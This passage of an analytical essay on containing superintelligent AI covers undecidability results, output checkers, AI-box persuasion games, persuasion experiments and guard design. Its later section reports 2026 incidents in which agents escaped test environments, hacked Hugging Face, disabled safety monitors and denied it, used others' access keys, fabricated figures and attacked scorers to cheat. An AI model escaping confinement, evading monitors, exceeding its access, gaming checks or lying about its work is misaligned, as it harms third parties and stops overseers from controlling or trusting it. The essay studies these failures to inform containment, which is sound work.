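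Yampolskiy had already granted the distinction between arbitrary and particular programs. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that we would have roughly no chance of controlling a superintelligence from outer space, but that fortunately this is not the task. Yampolskiy doubted that the distinction would help in practice. He observed that a leading machine-learning conference draws more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if each safety researcher were ten times as productive as the other researchers, the chance that the first general AI came from people who had designed it to be safe would be only about 9 per cent. He argued that in the other 91 per cent of cases we would face an arbitrary AI.

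Conference attendance is weak evidence about who will build what. The argument also shifts between two meanings of "arbitrary". In Rice's theorem, the word means that a method must work for every possible program. A system whose makers never thought about safety is arbitrary in the everyday sense, but it is still one program, and the theorem leaves open whether somebody could analyse it. Analysing it would probably be very hard, because it would be enormous and nobody would have designed it to be understood.

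Each time a system rewrites itself, its safety has to be established again. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system that is safe now will stay safe after its next modification. Operators could forbid modifications or check each new version before it runs. Either approach would slow development, and the check might not produce an answer.

Alfonseca and colleagues also made a more practical argument about busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many marks before halting as any machine with the same number of states can. When they wrote, the five-state case was unsettled because about 40 small machines seemed to run forever but nobody could prove it. They thought inspecting a superintelligence must be even harder. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Mathematicians had needed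 decades to get that far, so Alfonseca and colleagues were right that such analysis is hard. But it was possible to analyze these machines without a general method for all machines.

### Finite machines

A real computer has finite memory. With *m* bits it can be in at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> different states. If it receives no new input and runs for 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps without doing harm, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it will only repeat itself. A checker could therefore run the program for that long to find out whether it ever does harm, but nobody could wait for the result. Even 300 bits, enough to store 37 letters, allow about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states.

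Pérez-Acle proved that no shortcut always works. Suppose programs may run for only a limited number of steps. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before the limit, the program has time to do the opposite, and the prediction is wrong. So a checker that is never wrong must sometimes take roughly as long as the program is allowed to run. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion about agents with bounded memory and running time. Whether such an agent is safe is decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists expect the worst cases of such problems to take too long to solve in practice.

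Most programs are far from the worst case. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random and found that, of those he could classify, 1.6 per cent performed a forbidden operation. Watching the first 128 steps was enough to catch all of them. However, a superintelligence that knew how the checker worked could write a program designed to get past it, so operators can infer little from the low failure rate of random programs about the system that worries them most.

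### Caution and walls

Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Most guards would care much more about stopping harm than about allowing everything harmless. The theorem does not rule out a cautious checker that passes only the programs it can prove harmless and rejects the rest, including the Goldbach program. Engineers already use such a checker, the eBPF verifier, which lets small programs into the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe.

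Such a checker will reject some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program, only slightly longer than the checker, that runs the checker on its own text and does harm if it passes. A checker that never passes a harmful program must reject this one, which therefore never does harm. Rejecting that program loses nothing useful, but a crude checker may reject many more. In Pérez-Acle's survey of tiny machines, a rule that rejected any machine containing a forbidden operation accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. More careful methods reached a verdict on 98.2 per cent of 483,641 short programs and were never wrong.

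Operators can also tolerate a checker that rejects many harmless programs, because they need only one that does the job and is written in a way the checker can verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They propose starting from components proved to behave as required and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof, which gives an unlimited supply of systems with the same guarantee. Alfonseca and colleagues reply to such proposals that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not do its job under those restrictions. They may be right, but this is an engineering judgement that doesn't follow from their theorem.

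Operators can contain a program without predicting whether it would cause harm. If they run the Goldbach program on a computer that isn't connected to anything dangerous, nobody gets hurt whether or not it finds an exception, so they don't need to solve its harming problem. At one point, the 2021 paper supposes that people have completely contained a superintelligence and can test it at leisure, and asks whether they could then verify that it was safe to let out. Undecidability is an obstacle to that verification. Whether the containment would hold is a separate question that depends on the hardware, the software and the guards.

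### Judging what comes out

Isolating a superintelligence is no longer enough once its useful output has to leave confinement. The operators then need a way to check the output, and if the output can be any program at all, the theorem applies to the checker. No algorithm can always reach a decision, pass every harmless program and block every harmful one. A checker that never passes a harmful program must therefore reject some harmless ones or leave them undecided. Using another AI as the checker does not help, since it would be a program too.

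Melo and colleagues suggest a judge that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy. They add a limit on running time so that there is always an output to examine. This guarantees that whatever leaves the box meets the judge's standard. The operators still have to write a standard that captures what they care about, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty.

The journal version of Alfonseca's paper concedes, as the preprint does not, that the best case in practice is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That rate combines two kinds of error, rejecting harmless machines and approving harmful ones. A cautious judge can avoid the dangerous kind, approving harmful machines, altogether by rejecting more.

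If the operators accept only formal proofs, the judge does not have to reject any valid ones. Lean could check the Riemann proof even though Alpöge says he does not yet understand all of it. People still had to confirm that the files stated the right theorem, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explained on the day of the announcement.

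Undecidability is largely irrelevant to the hospital's new drug. The hospital cannot judge the drug because nobody knows enough about the human body, and a molecule is not a program. The theorem assumes this kind of ignorance away. In HaltHarm, the harmful step is an instruction called HarmHumans(), so harm is defined in advance and the checker only has to determine whether the program will reach that instruction. With a real drug, recognising the harm may be the hardest part.

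### What the press reported

The paper's theorem shows that no single method can sort all programs into harmful and harmless. It doesn't show that nobody could control one particular machine, though the paper's title invites that reading and some press coverage adopted it. Motherboard wrote in 2016 that once an AI became superintelligent it would be "impossible to contain it", and Mind Matters (2022) quotes a ScienceAlert headline from September 2022, "Researchers Say It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI". If the theorem did imply this, it would also imply that nobody could control a web browser, which runs whatever programs websites send it.

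Alfonseca and colleagues similarly observe that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety, yet are confident, for all practical purposes, that none of them will start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle the question.

The proof does not depend on the program being intelligent. HaltHarm is a few lines long, pursues no goals, and could be written by a student. To show that a superintelligence would be harder to contain than HaltHarm, one has to identify something the superintelligence could do that HaltHarm cannot, such as finding faults in its box or persuading its guards.

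## Persuading the people who guard the box

Unlike HaltHarm, a superintelligence might persuade people to let it out of its computer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an oracle in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, inside a concrete bunker, with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. According to the paper, a well-designed physical box would leave the oracle with only social engineering, which means getting people to break the security rules.

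Guards are a separate weakness because they have to be open to persuasion. There would be no point in a gatekeeper reading a system's answers if they could never change her mind. If the machine in the research hospital reports that a drug already in use is killing patients, she should take the report seriously. But the operators also need her to resist the system when it is wrong, and she may have no way to tell when that is.

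*Artificial Influence* (2023) gives several reasons to expect AI systems to persuade better than dedicated humans. They can draft many replies and send only the best one, they never tire, and they have no reputation to protect. These advantages don't show that there is an argument that would persuade every guard, since a guard can always say no. Yudkowsky argues in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that if you can't think of an argument that would convince you, this shows only that your search failed. He is right, but the failure doesn't show that such an argument exists either.

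### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test whether he could persuade people to release an advanced AI from a box, if they wanted to keep it there and said they could not imagine being talked into releasing it. He played the AI and the other person played the gatekeeper in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, Yudkowsky paid. Nathan Russell played in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both released it.

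He wrote down the full rules only after the second game, though he says he followed the AI player's rules in both. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. The AI player can't use real bribes or threats, or trick the gatekeeper into typing the words of release. Getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape doesn't count as a win either. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can state that it has supplied one. The AI player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs.

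People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two, which brought his overall record to three wins in five. He stopped because he didn't like "the person I turned into when I started to lose".

Others have also played the AI box game. *AI boxing containment*, a reference page on LessWrong, records 26 games by Justin Corwin. He approached his opponents himself, set no time limit, and got out in many but not all of the games. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. A more recent player described a defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Players choose whether to write up their games, so these reports don't give a reliable success rate.

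Yudkowsky's five games are too few to show how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if they were a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Nor do the games show that gatekeepers resist better when they have thousands of dollars to lose. Both of Yudkowsky's defeats came in the three games with those stakes, but that would happen by chance three times in ten even if the stakes made no difference.

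The games do refute the claim they were designed to test. McFadzean said he could not imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to make him release it, but he then released a human playing the AI. This one case is enough to show that a guard's confidence that she will refuse is poor evidence that she will.

It is much harder to say what the games imply about a real box. A gatekeeper who gives in during a game loses a few dollars and releases nothing, and might have refused a real machine. But a real superintelligence would be far more capable than Yudkowsky and could offer cures that worked. Weighing these differences requires knowing why the gatekeepers gave in, and the rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky reasonably wanted to stop critics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have held out, but secrecy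 also stops anyone from checking whether the winning argument depended on the situation being a game. The stakes are also unclear. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* mentions a bet in which the gatekeeper risked $20 and Yudkowsky risked nothing, while in his 2002 account he was the one who would have paid.

As a partial remedy, the computer scientist Hal Finney suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and give her reasons to keep the AI in. Readers could then have judged how firm she was without seeing the game. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

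### Experiments with real AI systems

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI systems persuade people in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. A computer randomly assigned them to discuss the proposal with an AI system or a human persuader, or to have a control chat about something unpolitical. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

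The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows the shift each group produced compared with the control chat, and how many points further the AI systems moved people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
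| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showing them what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the average AI system.

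Normally the AI answered at once with nearly 300 words, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues think its advantage came mostly from the amount of information it could deliver. That information did not have to be true, since participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

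In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Earlier research found a much smaller difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared messages written by AI and by humans, and found an average advantage for AI of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The studies covered many different settings, and the paper warns that the average could hide real differences between them. For a guard who talks to a recent model, the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues seem the better guide, because they tested recent models in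 live conversation against people selected for their skill.

### From opinions to open doors

A guard faces a different decision from these participants. Someone who rates releasing the system at 0 out of 100 and moves up by 13 points is still firmly against it. Of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, though, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans. But they risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The donors gave a well-known charity at most a pound, which they had just received. A guard who opened the box would break the central rule of her job and might endanger everyone.

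She would also know she was talking to an AI that might try to get out. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive, so knowing this may protect her less than one would hope. Still, a label is a much weaker warning than a briefing about what the system may try to do.

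The persuasion also largely wore off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. This is less reassuring for containment than for an election campaign, because a guard has to stay persuaded only long enough to open the box. Guards might also talk to a system every day for years, and these experiments did not test whether repeated conversations increase the effect.

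So we can't use these results to calculate the probability that a trained guard would give in. But they make it hard to argue that a guard is safe because she can resist skilled human persuaders. Current systems are already more persuasive than those people in text, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive still.

### Choosing and supervising the guards

People who favour boxes reply that no sensible operator would rely on one ordinary person. Operators can screen their guards, train them, change them often and give none of them the power to release the system.

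Operators could screen guards by having candidates talk to the most persuasive AI systems available and rejecting those who gave way. This would help at least somewhat, but the only way to find out whether the remaining guards can resist a superintelligence is to let them talk to one. It is harder to assess how much training would help. Hackenburg and colleagues coached the persuaders and not their audiences, so their results do not show how much people can learn to resist.

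The follow-up survey gives some support for rotating guards, since most of the effect of an ordinary conversation should wear off after several months away from the system. But rotation also gives the system more people to try to persuade. If one guard in a hundred would give in, a rota of fifty has about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one such person, compared with one per cent for a single guard. Requiring two guards to agree lowers the risk for any pair to one in ten thousand if they decide independently. They may not, because an argument that convinces one careful person is more likely to convince another.

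Denying guards the power to release the AI is the most useful of these measures, but the AI-box games did not test it. Yudkowsky's rules gave a single gatekeeper both the power and the right to free the AI. He listed variants with committees, and with a guard who could open the box but had no right to, and left them for others to try. A guard without the power to open the box would have to persuade a colleague who had never spoken to the system, and could argue only at human speed.

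However, somebody has to be able to change the rules, if only to repair the box, and that person will hear about the system from those who talk to it. Guards who cannot open the door can still act on the system's advice, as Alice the chemist does. The owners may also decide to release the system without any persuasion from it.

Operators can also limit what the guards read. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that an oracle able to answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need considerably longer to manipulate anyone. The experiment with slowed AI supports the general idea, but the slowed system was still about as persuasive as an elite debater after coaching.

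Machines could also serve as guards. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong for a chain of AI systems, in which people check a system slightly cleverer than themselves, that system checks a slightly cleverer one, and so on up to the superintelligence. No human would then have to judge a mind far beyond their own. But Armstrong acknowledges that one system in the chain might misjudge the next. People would also have to trust the first system, and building one that deserves that trust may be as hard as building a trustworthy superintelligence.

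### When advice becomes hard to refuse

Careful supervision of guards does little to prevent a slower process that requires no deception. People follow the system's advice because the advice is good, and after some years they can no longer easily do without it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of APACHE, a computer program that advised doctors. Earlier authors had warned that as the profession came to trust it, doctors might begin to follow its recommendations automatically and find them harder and harder to challenge, until the program in effect made the clinical decisions. They didn't report that this had happened, but the mechanism is easy to believe. If a doctor overrules a respected program and the patient dies, she will have to explain herself, whereas if she followed the program she can point to its recommendation. Following it is therefore safer for her career, even if her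 own judgement is just as good.

Sotala and Yampolskiy make a similar point about officials, who often follow procedure strictly to avoid blame and could avoid it even better by following an AI. They also mention robots that point out hostile snipers to soldiers. Once the soldiers trust the robot enough to fire wherever it points, they are arguably carrying out its orders, and giving the robot its own gun would make little practical difference.

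If the hospital's machine is right more often than its doctors, a good doctor should usually defer to it. But patients would then be worse off whenever it was switched off. Suppose that a week's shutdown for inspection would cause a hundred deaths, and that the operators think there is one chance in a thousand that the machine is dangerous and the inspection would reveal it in time. On a simple count of expected deaths, they should go ahead only if they think a dangerous machine would kill more than 100,000 people. A superintelligence might kill far more than that, so the inspection could well be justified. But the hundred deaths would be nearly certain, and the inspectors would probably find nothing. Each improvement in the machine also increases the number of deaths that the next shutdown would cause.

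The hospital could reduce its dependence by switching the machine off for one week every year and letting the doctors decide alone. This would keep up their skills and show that the hospital can manage without it. But some patients whom the machine could have saved would die that week, and the hospital would have to explain to their families why it had been switched off.

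## Failures of containment in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers lost control of agents they were testing or using for their own work. None of the agents was a superintelligence, and few had to persuade anyone. Even so, these incidents are the best-documented cases of AI systems getting past limits their operators had set. People disagree about what they imply for containing a much more intelligent system.

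### The incidents

The largest incident began with OpenAI's tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated at OpenAI's request. They counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 that joined the attack, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. By then the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The cryptographer Matthew Green adds in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that a team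 at OpenAI saw an agent posting to the board in late May and did nothing.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of real organisations during tests that were supposed to be offline. By September it had disclosed four such incidents, according to the Hindustan Times. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which real systems installed. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the earliest of the tests disclosed in July took place in April, so a breach may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

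The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August on a cybersecurity challenge it had run 122 times. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes how agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. The agents tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to win over the person who could approve it. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two.

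Green also mentions a smaller case in which Google's Gemini model interfered with some websites. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, in The New Indian Express, lists Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies whose agents got out of test environments.

OpenAI tightened its security over the summer, but on 20 September another agent got out during a training run and reached an outside chatbot, and the company paused further training of its latest model in response. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), two agents on ordinary coding jobs in early October switched off or removed software meant to catch misbehaviour, and one of them then denied this to the programmer. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never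 ran them.

Two days earlier, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI. He accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Even if the larger figure is right, it does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet ruled on any of the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

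### Escapes and misused access

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through gaps that OpenAI's engineers had not found or had not closed. They did not hide anything in an answer that OpenAI wanted from them, so the attack did not really test the premise that a system much cleverer than its guards can misuse what comes out of its box. The attack is evidence about unintended channels, which the hospital would also have to close, but not about the drug design that the hospital would let out on purpose.

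Anthropic's models were hardly confined, because their tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* treats the Anthropic and OpenAI cases as different classes of failure. By its account, Anthropic's model mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise, while OpenAI's appears to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle.

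The British tests come closer to the premise. Those agents could reach the internet from inside their test environment, and they used it in ways the institute had not approved. Bhushan's diagnosis is that they could do more than they were authorized to do. The agent that removed its monitor in October is a better example still, because it gave the programmer a false report, and reports are the kind of output that operators permit and rely on.

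A system therefore need not be much cleverer than people to misuse a permitted channel. But in these cases people could tell afterwards what had gone wrong. The hospital's worry was a drug with a hidden effect that no trial would reveal, and none of the incidents was like that. (If one had been, nobody would know about it, so its absence from the list counts for little.)

### Blaming the environments

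Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had made a related complaint in July, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She thinks words like "rogue" lead people to see autonomy in what was a faulty reward for a task OpenAI had assigned.

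In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI acknowledges that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. The company had also told them to act like hackers. According to Green, when the agents' traffic crashed a server in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the environment without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the tests lacked proper monitoring. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible. In an interview for *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), engineer Daniel Alabi faults OpenAI for judging the risk only once, at the start, although a long task can create new risks as it goes on.

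Engineers could correct all of these mistakes. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, said in the Harvard Gazette article *When AI goes rogue* that his research group had published a paper in 2025 on software and hardware that would make such escapes harder. Some people told the group at the time that it was guarding against science fiction.

Better engineering would probably have prevented most of the incidents, but this is less reassuring for anyone hoping to contain a superintelligence. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that security experts think the agent might not have escaped if the test environment had been free of vulnerabilities. Every escape relies on some vulnerability, so better engineering helps only if engineers can find the vulnerabilities before the system does.

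Containment also depends on the people who configure and monitor the box. If Bonta is right that commercial pressure made them careless, that pressure is one of the causes of failure, and a technically better box would not remove it. His explanation faults OpenAI, but it gives little reason to be more confident in containment.

### Systems that look for gaps

In November, Russell asked how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". He considers the summer's events significant losses of control, and stresses that after breaking into Hugging Face, the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI.

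The number of agents helps to explain how they got so far. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* explains that OpenAI had put its agents in separate environments and expected them to work independently. But the agents could share what they found, so one success could help all of them. METR found that hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called this communication the scariest part of the incident and wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict against machines "just went up a lot".

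The agents also put the most effort into tasks they were least likely to solve honestly. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the hardest 22 per cent of the test. OpenAI found that the agents had judged some of these tasks impossible, and that this appeared to have led them to cheat. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had not reached legitimately.

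Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, says that such agents do what their makers programmed them to do. Scott Alexander grants in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that the AI was in some sense only doing what OpenAI told it, but he thinks people miss the point when they conclude that it wasn't a misaligned AI going rogue. He seems right, since Bostrom's smile-maximising machine also does what its makers told it to do. Khlaaf's faulty reward and Alexander's misaligned AI are largely two names for the same fault, and the choice of name doesn't make it easier to contain.

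In September OpenAI disclosed six other incidents, several of which arose in ordinary work. These incidents count against the stronger objection that OpenAI had asked for hacking, and that developers could prevent such failures by taking more care with hacking tests. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that was asked to look up some earnings figures. It used other people's access keys without permission and, when it still could not find the figures, made them up. In another case, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, collaborating agents put a workbook on a public website although their instructions explicitly limited them to local files. The harm was slight, but nobody had told these agents to hack.

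Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, went further in lectures that he and Wiblin published in November. Speaking only for himself, he argued that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The two main differences, he said, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

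Those omissions matter because an agent trying to fool a scorer has little use for a stranger's computers once the scorer accepts its answer, while an agent seeking lasting control would have strong reason to keep them and hide that it had. The comparison is more persuasive about the agents' abilities. They could break into systems, divide up work and cover their tracks, and OpenAI was relying on their goals, which it had not verified, to keep them from doing worse.

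Christiano also thinks the available remedies are only partial. When developers penalise cheating, he says, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If so, a developer who penalises a system for its past escapes may make its next escape harder to notice.

Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, is mainly concerned about late detection. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that we cannot contain or control what we cannot see. The events of July support her first claim, since OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after their victim announced the break-in. Her second claim is too strong, because a sealed box contains what is in it whether or not anybody is watching. But a useful box has to let some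 things through, and operators who cannot see them will not know when to close it.

### From these agents to a superintelligence

A superintelligence would almost certainly escape from a box like the one that failed to hold these limited systems, since it could presumably find any gap that they found. Their escape is weaker evidence about the better boxes that anyone who takes the problem seriously would use. OpenAI's environment fell short of at least three of the six requirements that Babcock and colleagues had drawn up ten years earlier. It did not block unintended outputs, keep agents in separate tests from communicating, or stop them from altering records of their own activity. An air-gapped machine that met all six requirements would be much harder to escape.

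The year's incidents are still relevant despite the weakness of the boxes, because the agents were also far from superintelligent. Whether a system gets out depends on how its abilities compare with the strength of the box, and these incidents are little evidence of what happens when both are much greater. They are discouraging in one respect, because OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, and a more capable system would probably find more of them. But defenders can also use AI to look for flaws, and even a superintelligence can't send data over a cable that doesn't exist.

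The mistake most likely to recur with a superintelligence is underestimating its abilities. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI told the news site Axios that the incidents resulted from insufficient controls and models advancing faster than the company had expected. A developer that underestimates its model will use containment designed for a weaker one. This can happen at any level of ability, and it matters more as models become more dangerous. Developers could guard against it by always designing containment for a far stronger system than the one they have, but this would cost more, and the extra restrictions would make the system less useful.

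### Evidence that would separate the readings

Both readings fit what happened in July, so the rate of escapes after developers repair their environments is a better test. If the environments were mainly to blame, escapes should become rare and stay rare as models improve. If the deeper cause is that models persistently search for gaps, escapes should return as models become more capable, and each generation should need stronger containment than the last.

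Researchers could directly test whether any practical standard of security holds as models become more capable, or whether the standard has to keep rising too. They could put successive models in one unchanged environment, then put one model in a series of increasingly secure environments, using dummy targets in both tests so that an escape would hurt nobody. The results would cover only existing models, but a clear trend would be much better evidence about a superintelligence than a list of accidents.

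The evidence so far is mixed. The September escape came after OpenAI had strengthened its security, which favours the second reading. According to California's complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, much faster than in July, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stopped it. Bonta also cites OpenAI research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If other developers find the same, it will be hard to argue that the trouble lies only in the environments. The October cases are harder to interpret. One of the two agents had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and switched off safety alerts that went to the security team. OpenAI does not know whether its agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring, and says it has no "satisfying explanation".

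It would also help to know how many runs passed without incident, because eighty losses of control in a thousand runs would be alarming, while eighty in ten million might mean that containment nearly always held. OpenAI warns that its reports of individual cases do not show how often its models misbehave. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. But more people were looking for incidents after the news from Hugging Face, and the figure is not adjusted for the number of agents running.

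The British institute reported 122 runs, and agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of them, although this figure combines several models and one model took most of the actions. If the institute improved the set-up and then saw no such actions in another 122 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5 per cent. That would be progress for testing current models, but a poor guarantee for a system whose first escape might be irreversible.

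A fall in reported incidents would also be ambiguous, because the agents might be misbehaving less or hiding it better. Developers could get some idea of which by having human testers stage a hundred escapes without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught only half, it would probably be missing real escapes too. An agent that knew how the monitoring worked might be harder to catch than the testers.

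Outsiders also need to be able to check what the companies report. Mickens finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts plausible but says the public cannot fully verify them. He adds that some security researchers suspect the companies of using the disclosures to advertise how powerful their models are. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. If the California case goes to trial, the state may obtain records of the other incidents it alleges. Independent engineers could then work out how many came from mistakes a competent team would have caught, and how many from flaws nobody knew about until an agent used them.

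## How long containment can last and what it is good for

Records like these could help engineers estimate how often a box fails, and premise 3, that small chances of escape add up over time, depends on that number. Let *p* be the chance of an escape in one year, and suppose that the years are independent. The box then holds for one year with probability 1 − *p* and for *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one escape in *n* years is therefore

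1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 2 per cent, this comes to about 45 per cent over 30 years. Nobody knows the real figure for a superintelligence, but to keep the total risk below 1 per cent over 30 years, operators would have to keep the yearly risk below about one in 3,000.

If the risk instead starts at 2 per cent and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 4 per cent, and the chance that the system ever escapes is slightly less than that. About half of that chance falls in the first year.

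If the yearly risks of escape add up to a finite sum and none of them reaches 100 per cent, the box has some chance of holding forever. If the sum grows without limit, the system is certain to escape eventually, though this may take a very long time. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on. That sum grows without limit, yet the chance of an escape within a century would be only about 10 per cent, and it would take hundreds of trillions of years to reach one half. So even if no box holds forever, this could make no difference to anyone. A critic of containment has to make the stronger claim that the risk becomes large within decades.

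### Better boxes and cleverer systems

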